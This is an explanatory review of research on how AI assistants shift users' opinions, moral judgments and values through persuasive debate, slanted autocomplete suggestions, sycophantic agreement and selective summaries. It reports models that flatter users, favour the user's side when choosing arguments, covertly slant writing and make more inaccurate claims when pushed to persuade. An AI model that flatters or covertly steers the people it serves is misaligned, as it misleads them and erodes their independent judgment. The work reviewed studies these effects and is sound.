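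Limiting the AI changed the length of its replies, their speed and the number of claims all at once, so we can't tell from this test whether the claims alone were responsible. The 2025 experiments provide separate evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques popular with campaigners, deep canvassing (which begins by asking about the other person's views) and moral reframing (which ties a policy to the listener's moral values), did worse than the simple instruction. Both may work better when a human uses them.

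In Chen and colleagues' study, the same instruction to supply facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also rated 4,790 conversations for the techniques used. The prominence of named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how much the conversations persuaded people. Suggestions for concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, and direct rebuttal had a negative one.

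Causation in those relationships may partly run the other way, since a model might suggest calling a representative only once the person is starting to agree. Rating how prominent the evidence is also differs from counting claims. The two sets of findings can therefore both be right, but they show that the advantage of telling a model to supply facts depends on the model. For petitions, that instruction was the least effective of the eight strategies, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model choose among all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

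Post-training can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no clear difference.

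A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than its training does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The difference presumably came from OpenAI's post-training, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive. An ordinary product update can apparently change how persuasive an assistant is when someone tells it to argue.

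### Why personal details add little

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI models only slightly more persuasive, although many people expect AI persuasion to work by exploiting what a system knows about its user. They tested three methods: giving models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that came with such details, and using personal details to select the most persuasive reply. Some versions also included age, gender, education, party and political knowledge. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring a message to the reader.

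Tailoring can help only if different arguments persuade different people. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as a sign that people differ less in this respect than campaigners assume, so the best argument for one voter is usually a good one for another. The design of the experiments may also contribute to the result, because people state their objections during a conversation and the model can answer them with or without a profile. The experiments therefore compared a conversation that was already partly tailored with one in which the model also had some extra information at the start.

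These models had nine demographic and political details about each person, but a personal assistant may have ten years of questions about someone's health, work and family. It might know which worries matter most to the office worker, or whose opinion she respects. Personalisation could also have a larger effect on whether she keeps using the assistant and believes what it tells her. Researchers can't measure that in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

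### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the claims made in the conversations. They used one model to extract 466,769 claims and another, with web search, to score them. On a sample, the scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. 81 percent of the claims counted as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than its predecessor and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

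The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both the British and the election studies, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. The falsehoods more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones and adds doubtful ones.

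The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with fewer than 6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, in the study's average conversation.

People are poor at spotting the errors. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relationship to the participant's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. But persuasion can be accurate. Fact-checkers found that 99 percent of a sample of arguments from the conspiracy study were true. Accuracy is probably easier on a well-documented subject such as the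 Moon landings, because there is plenty of real evidence that they happened.

### Lowering and raising confidence

A conversation can also change how sure people are of a view they keep. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, had GPT-4 challenge, reinforce or neutrally discuss people's opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration. The study followed 1,293 adults through two surveys. GPT-4 lowered their confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and raised it less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the same drop in confidence in an experiment with 1,968 people, and no evidence of strengthening.

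This may be partly because people who hold an opinion strongly enough to state it have little room to become more certain. They have probably also heard the arguments for their own side, so a model that repeats them has less effect than one that raises an unfamiliar objection. After three exchanges, the office worker might still favour the housing law but be less sure that it will lower rents.

One short conversation with GPT-4 did not reliably reinforce what users already believed, even when the researchers told it to. Barnes expected assistants to have this effect, and they still might, either over hundreds of agreeable answers or by not raising objections that would have made users less certain. Neither experiment tested these possibilities.

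### Paid participants and captive attention

The people in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. Most would probably never have started a conversation about a topic like public-sector pay otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because long, fact-filled conversations persuade best but may be the hardest to get people to have. They add in later work that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. If a model were 5 points more persuasive than a debater but only a tenth as many people were willing to talk to it, the model would have less total effect.

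Participants also heard only one side. In an election, someone who has talked to a chatbot arguing for one candidate will see the other candidate's advertisements and argue with relatives. The surveys took place right after the conversation, before any of that could happen, and much of the change fades over the following months.

What people believe about the chatbot also affects how much it persuades them. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some on their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pools several experiments and finds that brief warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 48 percent, without clearly reducing people's general trust in AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*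 reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. The office worker would have less reason to be cautious, because she uses her assistant for tax forms and boiler repairs, gets no warning that it will try to persuade her, and may have trusted it for years.

Her assistant would not normally try to change her mind, either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that conversations changed people's views much more when researchers told the model to argue for a side. Without that instruction, the conversations meant to move people in a liberal direction had no detectable effect. Zu's records of ordinary use also contain few debates.

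## Influence through writing help, flattery and summaries

An assistant can also change a user's views while doing an ordinary task. When the office worker writes to her councillor about the housing law, the assistant may suggest a sentence she hadn't planned. It may take her side when she describes a quarrel with her sister. If she asks what the dispute over the law is about, the summary has to leave most of it out. She doesn't ask for the assistant's opinion in any of these cases, so she has little reason to be on her guard.

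### Suggested text

The main experimental method for studying writing help comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for an online discussion of whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others were split into two groups, and GPT-3 offered to continue their text whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. GPT-3 had hidden instructions to argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or ignore it.

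People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Reported opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than the shift of about 0.5 standard deviations in the writing itself.

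Participants who spent four to six minutes writing still produced posts that favored the assistant's position. The posts written in less than 160 seconds were the most slanted, so some paid participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 percent entirely as suggested. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those whose opinion matched the assistant's position said that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those who held the opposing view.

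The experiment lasted about six minutes and covered one subject, which Jakesch and colleagues chose partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers studied more contested subjects in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that they ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of testing to some of them. The opinions of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group's on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues found an effect of about the same size from an overt conversation about a different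 subject, basic income.

Another group in the first experiment read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. The list had a smaller effect than the suggestions, so the information in the arguments can't explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested an argument that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with GPT-4's slanted suggestions moved towards its position, while the control group did not move.

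The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". In the experiments on overt persuasion, by contrast, brief warnings cut the effect by about half. One possible reason is that a warning helps people discount somebody else's argument, but writers may no longer see an argument as somebody else's once they have put it in their own essay.

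### Why writing can change the writer's opinion

Jakesch and colleagues suggest an explanation from self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm opinions infer them partly from their own behaviour. If the office worker has no settled view of the housing law, she might accept a sentence about lower rents because it reads well, and build the rest of her letter around it. When a neighbour asks what she thinks a week later, she might remember arguing for the law and conclude that she must be in favour. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites related research in which people who had tailored a message to an audience later remembered and judged its subject in line with what they had written.

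Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not separate this explanation from two others. A writer who notices that her essay conflicts with her opinion might change the opinion to relieve the discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Or the suggestions might make one side's arguments easier to recall when the writer answers the survey.

According to Dolan, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested text. This counts against the simplest version of self-perception, in which people come to believe the sentences they accept. But the people who refused every suggestion may already have differed from the control group, and reading the suggestions could still have changed what they wrote. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combines 19 interviews with records of 1,291 writing sessions, describes how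 this might happen. Writers stopped searching their own memory for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones the assistant suggested.

Jakesch and colleagues found that people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had persuaded people, the posts should have drifted that way gradually, so the timing also helps to rule out that explanation.

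### Writing help without a deliberate slant

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant. When Jakesch and colleagues had people check a sample of their assistant's complete sentences, 86 percent supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant is unlikely to be so one-sided, so the results show how much a slanted product could influence users, rather than how much current products do.

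Research on ordinary assistants has found changes in what people write. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had none, though the comparison covered only about 70 essays. Language models also altered the claims in existing essays when asked only to correct the grammar. The experiment did not measure participants' opinions, but if people infer their opinions from what they write, heavy users might become less committed to a position, and perhaps more alike.

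Writers also bring their own biases. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote stories with stereotyped characters even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. An assistant's slant therefore may not appear in the finished text, and removing it doesn't guarantee neutral writing.

### Flattery and personal conflicts

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. An assistant that favours its user's views, rather than a particular policy, can still change the user's beliefs by making the user more certain of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had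 agreed that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases, according to a 2025 preprint of the same study.

The models rarely told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have lied to their girlfriend for two years about being unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

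Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to be sycophantic, and checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do. The other version did not take the user's side by default. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 804 other participants who read an imaginary dilemma and a single reply, probably because people care less about a stranger's quarrel.

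Neither of these experiments had a group that thought about the conflict without any AI, so the gap could come partly from the less agreeable version persuading people that they were at fault. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. If the office worker's assistant discusses only her side of the quarrel with her sister, she can become surer of it without being told anything false.

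### Agreement on political and other questions

A sycophantic assistant pushes different users in different directions. It tells a supporter of a housing law that her reasons are sound and tells an opponent the same about his. If both become more extreme, the average opinion stays the same while the gap between them widens. A writing assistant that favours the law would instead move both toward supporting it.

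*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more confident. They also inflated people's belief that they are better than average (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). However, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The shifts came from versions that Rathje's team had explicitly made more agreeable or more disagreeable.

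Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment gives the strongest evidence that ordinary agreement from a chatbot does not polarize people. Each of 1,510 Americans made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that behaved like ChatGPT, for others they talked with one instructed to be more supportive, and for the rest they used no chatbot.

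| Chatbot | Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary | 62% | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic | 77% | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot mostly supported people's leanings, but it narrowed the gap between the two sides by about a fifth. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

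They suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose the office worker is 60 percent sure that the housing law will lower rents, and her assistant agrees with 90 percent of users' correct hunches and 60 percent of their wrong ones. If she knows these rates, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 69 percent, while its disagreement should cut it to 27 percent. Agreement is much more common, so her confidence would stay at 60 percent on average. The answers still contain some information about who is right, so people who start on opposite sides tend to move closer together.

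Now suppose she believes the assistant is an impartial adviser that agrees with 80 percent of correct hunches and 20 percent of wrong ones. Its agreement would raise her confidence to 86 percent. If she asked again and treated a second agreement as new evidence, her confidence would rise to 96 percent. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a more complex model of this feedback, in which a user returns with a bolder version of an idea each time the chatbot approves it. Even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can become certain of something false.

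Evidence on whether real users discount flattery from AI is mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, as expected if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But Stanford reports that participants in the research on personal conflicts rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. People may find it easier to discount praise for an investment than praise for their conduct in a quarrel.

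The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their decisions. Some of that confidence was justified, because they became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. On questions of preference, there is no way to tell whether their decisions improved along with their confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may have stronger effects on topics tied to people's identity, which the mostly economic decisions in their study seldom involved.

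Agreement can also raise confidence without adding knowledge when a helper offers only evidence that fits a person's guess. Psychologists study this with a number puzzle. A person learns that 2, 4, 6 follows a hidden rule and guesses that the rule is even numbers rising by two. If the helper offers only examples like 8, 10, 12, the person will grow surer and may never discover that the rule is any three rising numbers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a task of this kind and compared ordinary GPT with versions that confirmed or challenged the participants' guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's bias towards what they already think.

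### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies train assistants partly on people's judgments of the assistants' answers. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes choose an answer because it takes their side, the assistant learns to take the user's side, even though nobody asked for that.

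The experiments on personal conflicts show that people reward agreement. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model's replies had become too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

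The incentive has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful than the ordinary one, so current products may already flatter people about as much as people like.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 people. A majority preferred a sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. By the end of one three-week study, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social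 interactions.

Those studies measured people's relationships and where they sought advice, not their political or moral opinions. The findings still matter for beliefs, because a friend or sister is often the person who would have disagreed with the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) observed related changes without deliberately making the assistant sycophantic. They had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and found that seeking advice from AI could affect how willing people were to seek it from humans. Most of the changes in how people saw the assistant came from repeated use, whether or not it remembered them.

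Memory could still make the answers themselves more flattering. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often agree more with users when given context from earlier interactions. An assistant that has talked to the office worker for ten years can usually predict which answer she would like.

### What a summary leaves out

An accurate summary can change an opinion through what it omits. In the earlier example, the office worker's attitude to the housing law was 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.4, because she expected lower rents but thought the town might lose a park. If she relies only on her assistant's summary, and it doesn't mention the park, her attitude will be 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. She might notice a false claim about rents and look it up, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to ask about a park.

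Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that ordinary models select arguments this way. Over a whole conversation, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The difference was already 23 points in its first reply to a standard message that described the decision and the user's leaning. Removing an instruction to be brief roughly doubled the length of the replies but hardly changed the balance of arguments.

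The chatbot's selection of facts and arguments also seems to influence decisions. People with opposite leanings ended up closer together when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts, and the balance of arguments predicted their choices better than flattery did. These are correlations within conversations that users helped to steer, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two chatbots. But they suggest that a polite, neutral tone would do little to protect users if the choice of facts were one-sided.

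Unlike the people in these conversations about decisions, the reader of a news summary may have no leaning and may never reply. The list of arguments about standardised testing is closer to a slanted summary, and it had a smaller effect than the suggestions did. A slightly slanted summary would probably also change people's views less than the written arguments in the British persuasion experiments did, but far more people read AI summaries than would agree to debate a chatbot.

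A summary also affects which sources people read. Pew Research Center examined Google searches from March 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Searches that bring up a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. But someone who reads only the summary depends on the assistant's choice of both sources and facts.

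An assistant asked for both sides must still decide which considerations to include and how much space to give each. Rahman and colleagues told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything, and the conversations still shifted people's value priorities for a short time.

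## Whether conversations change values as well as opinions

Conversations with chatbots can change how people judge particular acts and can briefly change their value priorities. The evidence for lasting changes in values is much weaker. Such a change would matter more than a changed opinion because it could affect many of a person's decisions.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Most research on changing values uses Schwartz's theory, which identifies ten basic values. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, describe how the theory arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar aims, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has four broad groups:

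| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring for people close to you), universalism (caring for everyone and for nature) | Self-enhancement |

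The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Those two groups focus on a person's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence have a social focus. Schwartz writes that people everywhere experience the conflicts between opposite groups of values. The office worker faces one when she weighs her son's safety against his independence.

If the theory is right, changing one value should also change others on the circle. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues review, students saw a made-up ranking of values attributed to their peers and wrote about why their peers might consider the top values important. The students then gave those values more importance and the opposite ones less.

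### Lasting order and momentary priorities

People's overall ranking of their values changes slowly. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The correlation between a person's ranking at the start and at the end averaged 0.61, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.64 for baby boomers but 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in long-term German surveys that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life.

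Some of this apparent change is probably noise. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether the people who cared most about a given value in one survey still did so in another. The correlation between the two surveys averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If values changed slowly and the questionnaire measured them perfectly, the one-year correlation would be close to 1, so much of the shortfall probably comes from imprecise questions or passing moods.

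The priorities a person applies in a single judgment change more easily. Russo and colleagues give the example of a song or film that makes pleasure seem important to someone who doesn't usually value it much. The office worker might generally put her family before her career, but give her career more weight for an hour after reading about a promotion. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values active at the moment of a choice predict it best. A brief shift could therefore have lasting consequences if she accepts a job in another city during that hour.

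### Moral judgments two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act itself. If the person had rated it above 5, the chatbot had hidden instructions to encourage leniency, for example by raising the motives and pressures behind the act. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot emphasised harm and alternatives that had been neglected. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four acts, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts again.

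| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence. The researchers also report that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

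The sample is small, and the rule for choosing a direction can exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Suppose the office worker usually thinks the manager's act deserves about a 6, but her answers vary from day to day. If she happens to answer 8, her next answer will probably be lower whatever the chatbot says. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, this drift would look like persuasion. The drift doesn't show up in the average for the neutral conversations, because high ratings that fall cancel out low ratings that rise.

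Moral judgments do vary this much. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, without trying to persuade them of anything. 49 percent of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed to the other side of the scale's midpoint. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. If the spread of answers stays the same, the change to expect from regression alone is:

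expected change = (1 − r) × (average rating − first rating)

With a correlation (r) of 0.66 between the two occasions and an average rating of 5.58, the high ratings in the Hong Kong experiment would fall by about 0.6 points without any persuasion, and the low ones would rise by about 0.8. The actual changes after two weeks were a fall of 0.67 and a rise of 1.48. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases and scales, but regression to the mean could account for nearly all of the lasting shift towards leniency and about half of the shift towards strictness.

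Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplementary analysis that compares the acts the chatbot argued about with acts from the neutral conversations, split into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Just after the conversations, only the ratings of acts the chatbot had argued about had clearly moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral conversations fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady. They conclude that the persuasion lasted.

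That pattern also means the gap between the two groups narrowed. The most useful test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups. Teng and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect lasted.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem by choosing the direction of influence at random. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone and, a week later, discuss the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on causing harm, and the other from what would produce the most good overall. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 SD in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 SD in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Regression should affect both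 groups alike, so it can't explain these gaps. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, and participants may have remembered their earlier conclusions.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also found large immediate changes. More than 30 percent of participants reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's objections. The study did not compare these with objections from a person, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results suggest that some people would have changed sides without reading any objections.

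### Changed judgments and changed values

A person can make a lasting change in how they judge an act without changing their values. If a chatbot suggests that the manager was under pressure and could easily reverse the promotion, the office worker may judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. In Fishbein's formula, her beliefs about the case have changed, but not how good or bad she finds each of its features. Teng and colleagues refer to "moral values" in their title, but they measured judgments of eight particular acts. Even the punishments participants thought the acts deserved did not change consistently.

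Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that about half of people's ratings of moral cases changed when they judged the same cases again a week later. If stable values determined moral judgments, the ratings should not have changed. A few judgments are therefore weak evidence about someone's values, whether or not that person has talked to a chatbot.

A better test is whether the influence extends to subjects the conversation didn't cover. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues had 274 Americans judge the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or alone, then rate 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion, gun restrictions and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination to follow moral rules, which was associated with lower support for 10 of the policies in the researchers' statistical model. The researchers suggest that people who focus on avoiding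 wrongdoing are reluctant to approve any change that might involve it. The other chatbot made people weigh consequences more heavily, but the model showed no link between this and their views on any policy.

This is some evidence of a broader change, though only the chatbot was randomly assigned. People who held more firmly to moral rules may have differed in other ways that affected their views on the policies. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

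In another experiment, the chatbot's influence did not spread to other topics. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot that argued for a cut, argued for an increase or stayed neutral. Both persuasive versions appealed to careful use of public money. Afterwards, the changes in the two persuaded groups' preferences differed by about 0.6 points on an eight-point scale. The groups did not differ significantly in how their preferences changed on five other areas of spending, including schools and the environment. If the conversations had made people value thrift more in general, some of those preferences would probably have changed too.

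Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position when it clashed with their politics. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the version that favoured cuts, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending than before. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral version, so the evidence for a backlash is weak.

### A chatbot that recommends nothing

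Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities directly in their experiment with chatbots instructed not to recommend anything. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from people seeking advice online. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered 19 questions about how much they resembled people with various values.

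Participants handled the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers also told the chatbots not to promote any values. They calculated each person's personal focus as:

personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE)/7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST)/10

OC, SE, CO and ST are the person's average ratings, on a six-point scale, for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Each weight is the number of questions in that group. Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal values and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4. The participants started at roughly that score.

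After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) more than in the group that read the list. Most of this came from self-enhancement, as people gave more weight to achievement and power but rated their concern for others about as highly as before. By the end of the next task, which took about six minutes, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points. With 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small remaining effect.

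The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the list, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the shift. The effect may have disappeared because it faded with time, or because the new dilemma brought other considerations to mind. In the second case, the shift could return when someone goes back to the original problem or discusses a similar one with an assistant. The participants were also advising strangers, and people discussing their own jobs and partners might react differently.

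All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, perhaps because commercial models tend to reflect the individualist priorities common in rich Western countries. But Rahman and colleagues did not detect participants becoming more alike in how they ranked their values or in the advice they wrote. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the differences between them stay the same. Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict who shifted, so how much people like or trust a chatbot is a poor guide to its influence on them.

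### Earlier exercises that lasted for weeks

Psychologists produced shifts of this size long before chatbots were common. Russo and colleagues review 25 experiments, most of which had small to medium effects. In one, ten pictures of Western or Chinese culture moved the values of students familiar with both cultures by about 0.4 SD.

The best evidence of a longer effect comes from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014). In a 30-minute exercise, students read evidence about the benefits of helping others, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them and wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. A control group did similar tasks about personality. In an experiment with 58 students, those who did the helping exercise still gave benevolence more importance four weeks later, by about 0.4 SD. Someone who asks an assistant for help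 with a charity speech might do some of the same things, but without a researcher choosing tasks to strengthen one value.

Only one other experiment in the review followed people for longer than that. Japanese participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. This increased the importance they gave to values, but three months later the increase had lasted for only three of them. Russo and colleagues suggest that political debate in Japan may have reinforced two of those, social justice and social order. They consider it unresolved whether such changes last, and warn that unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished.

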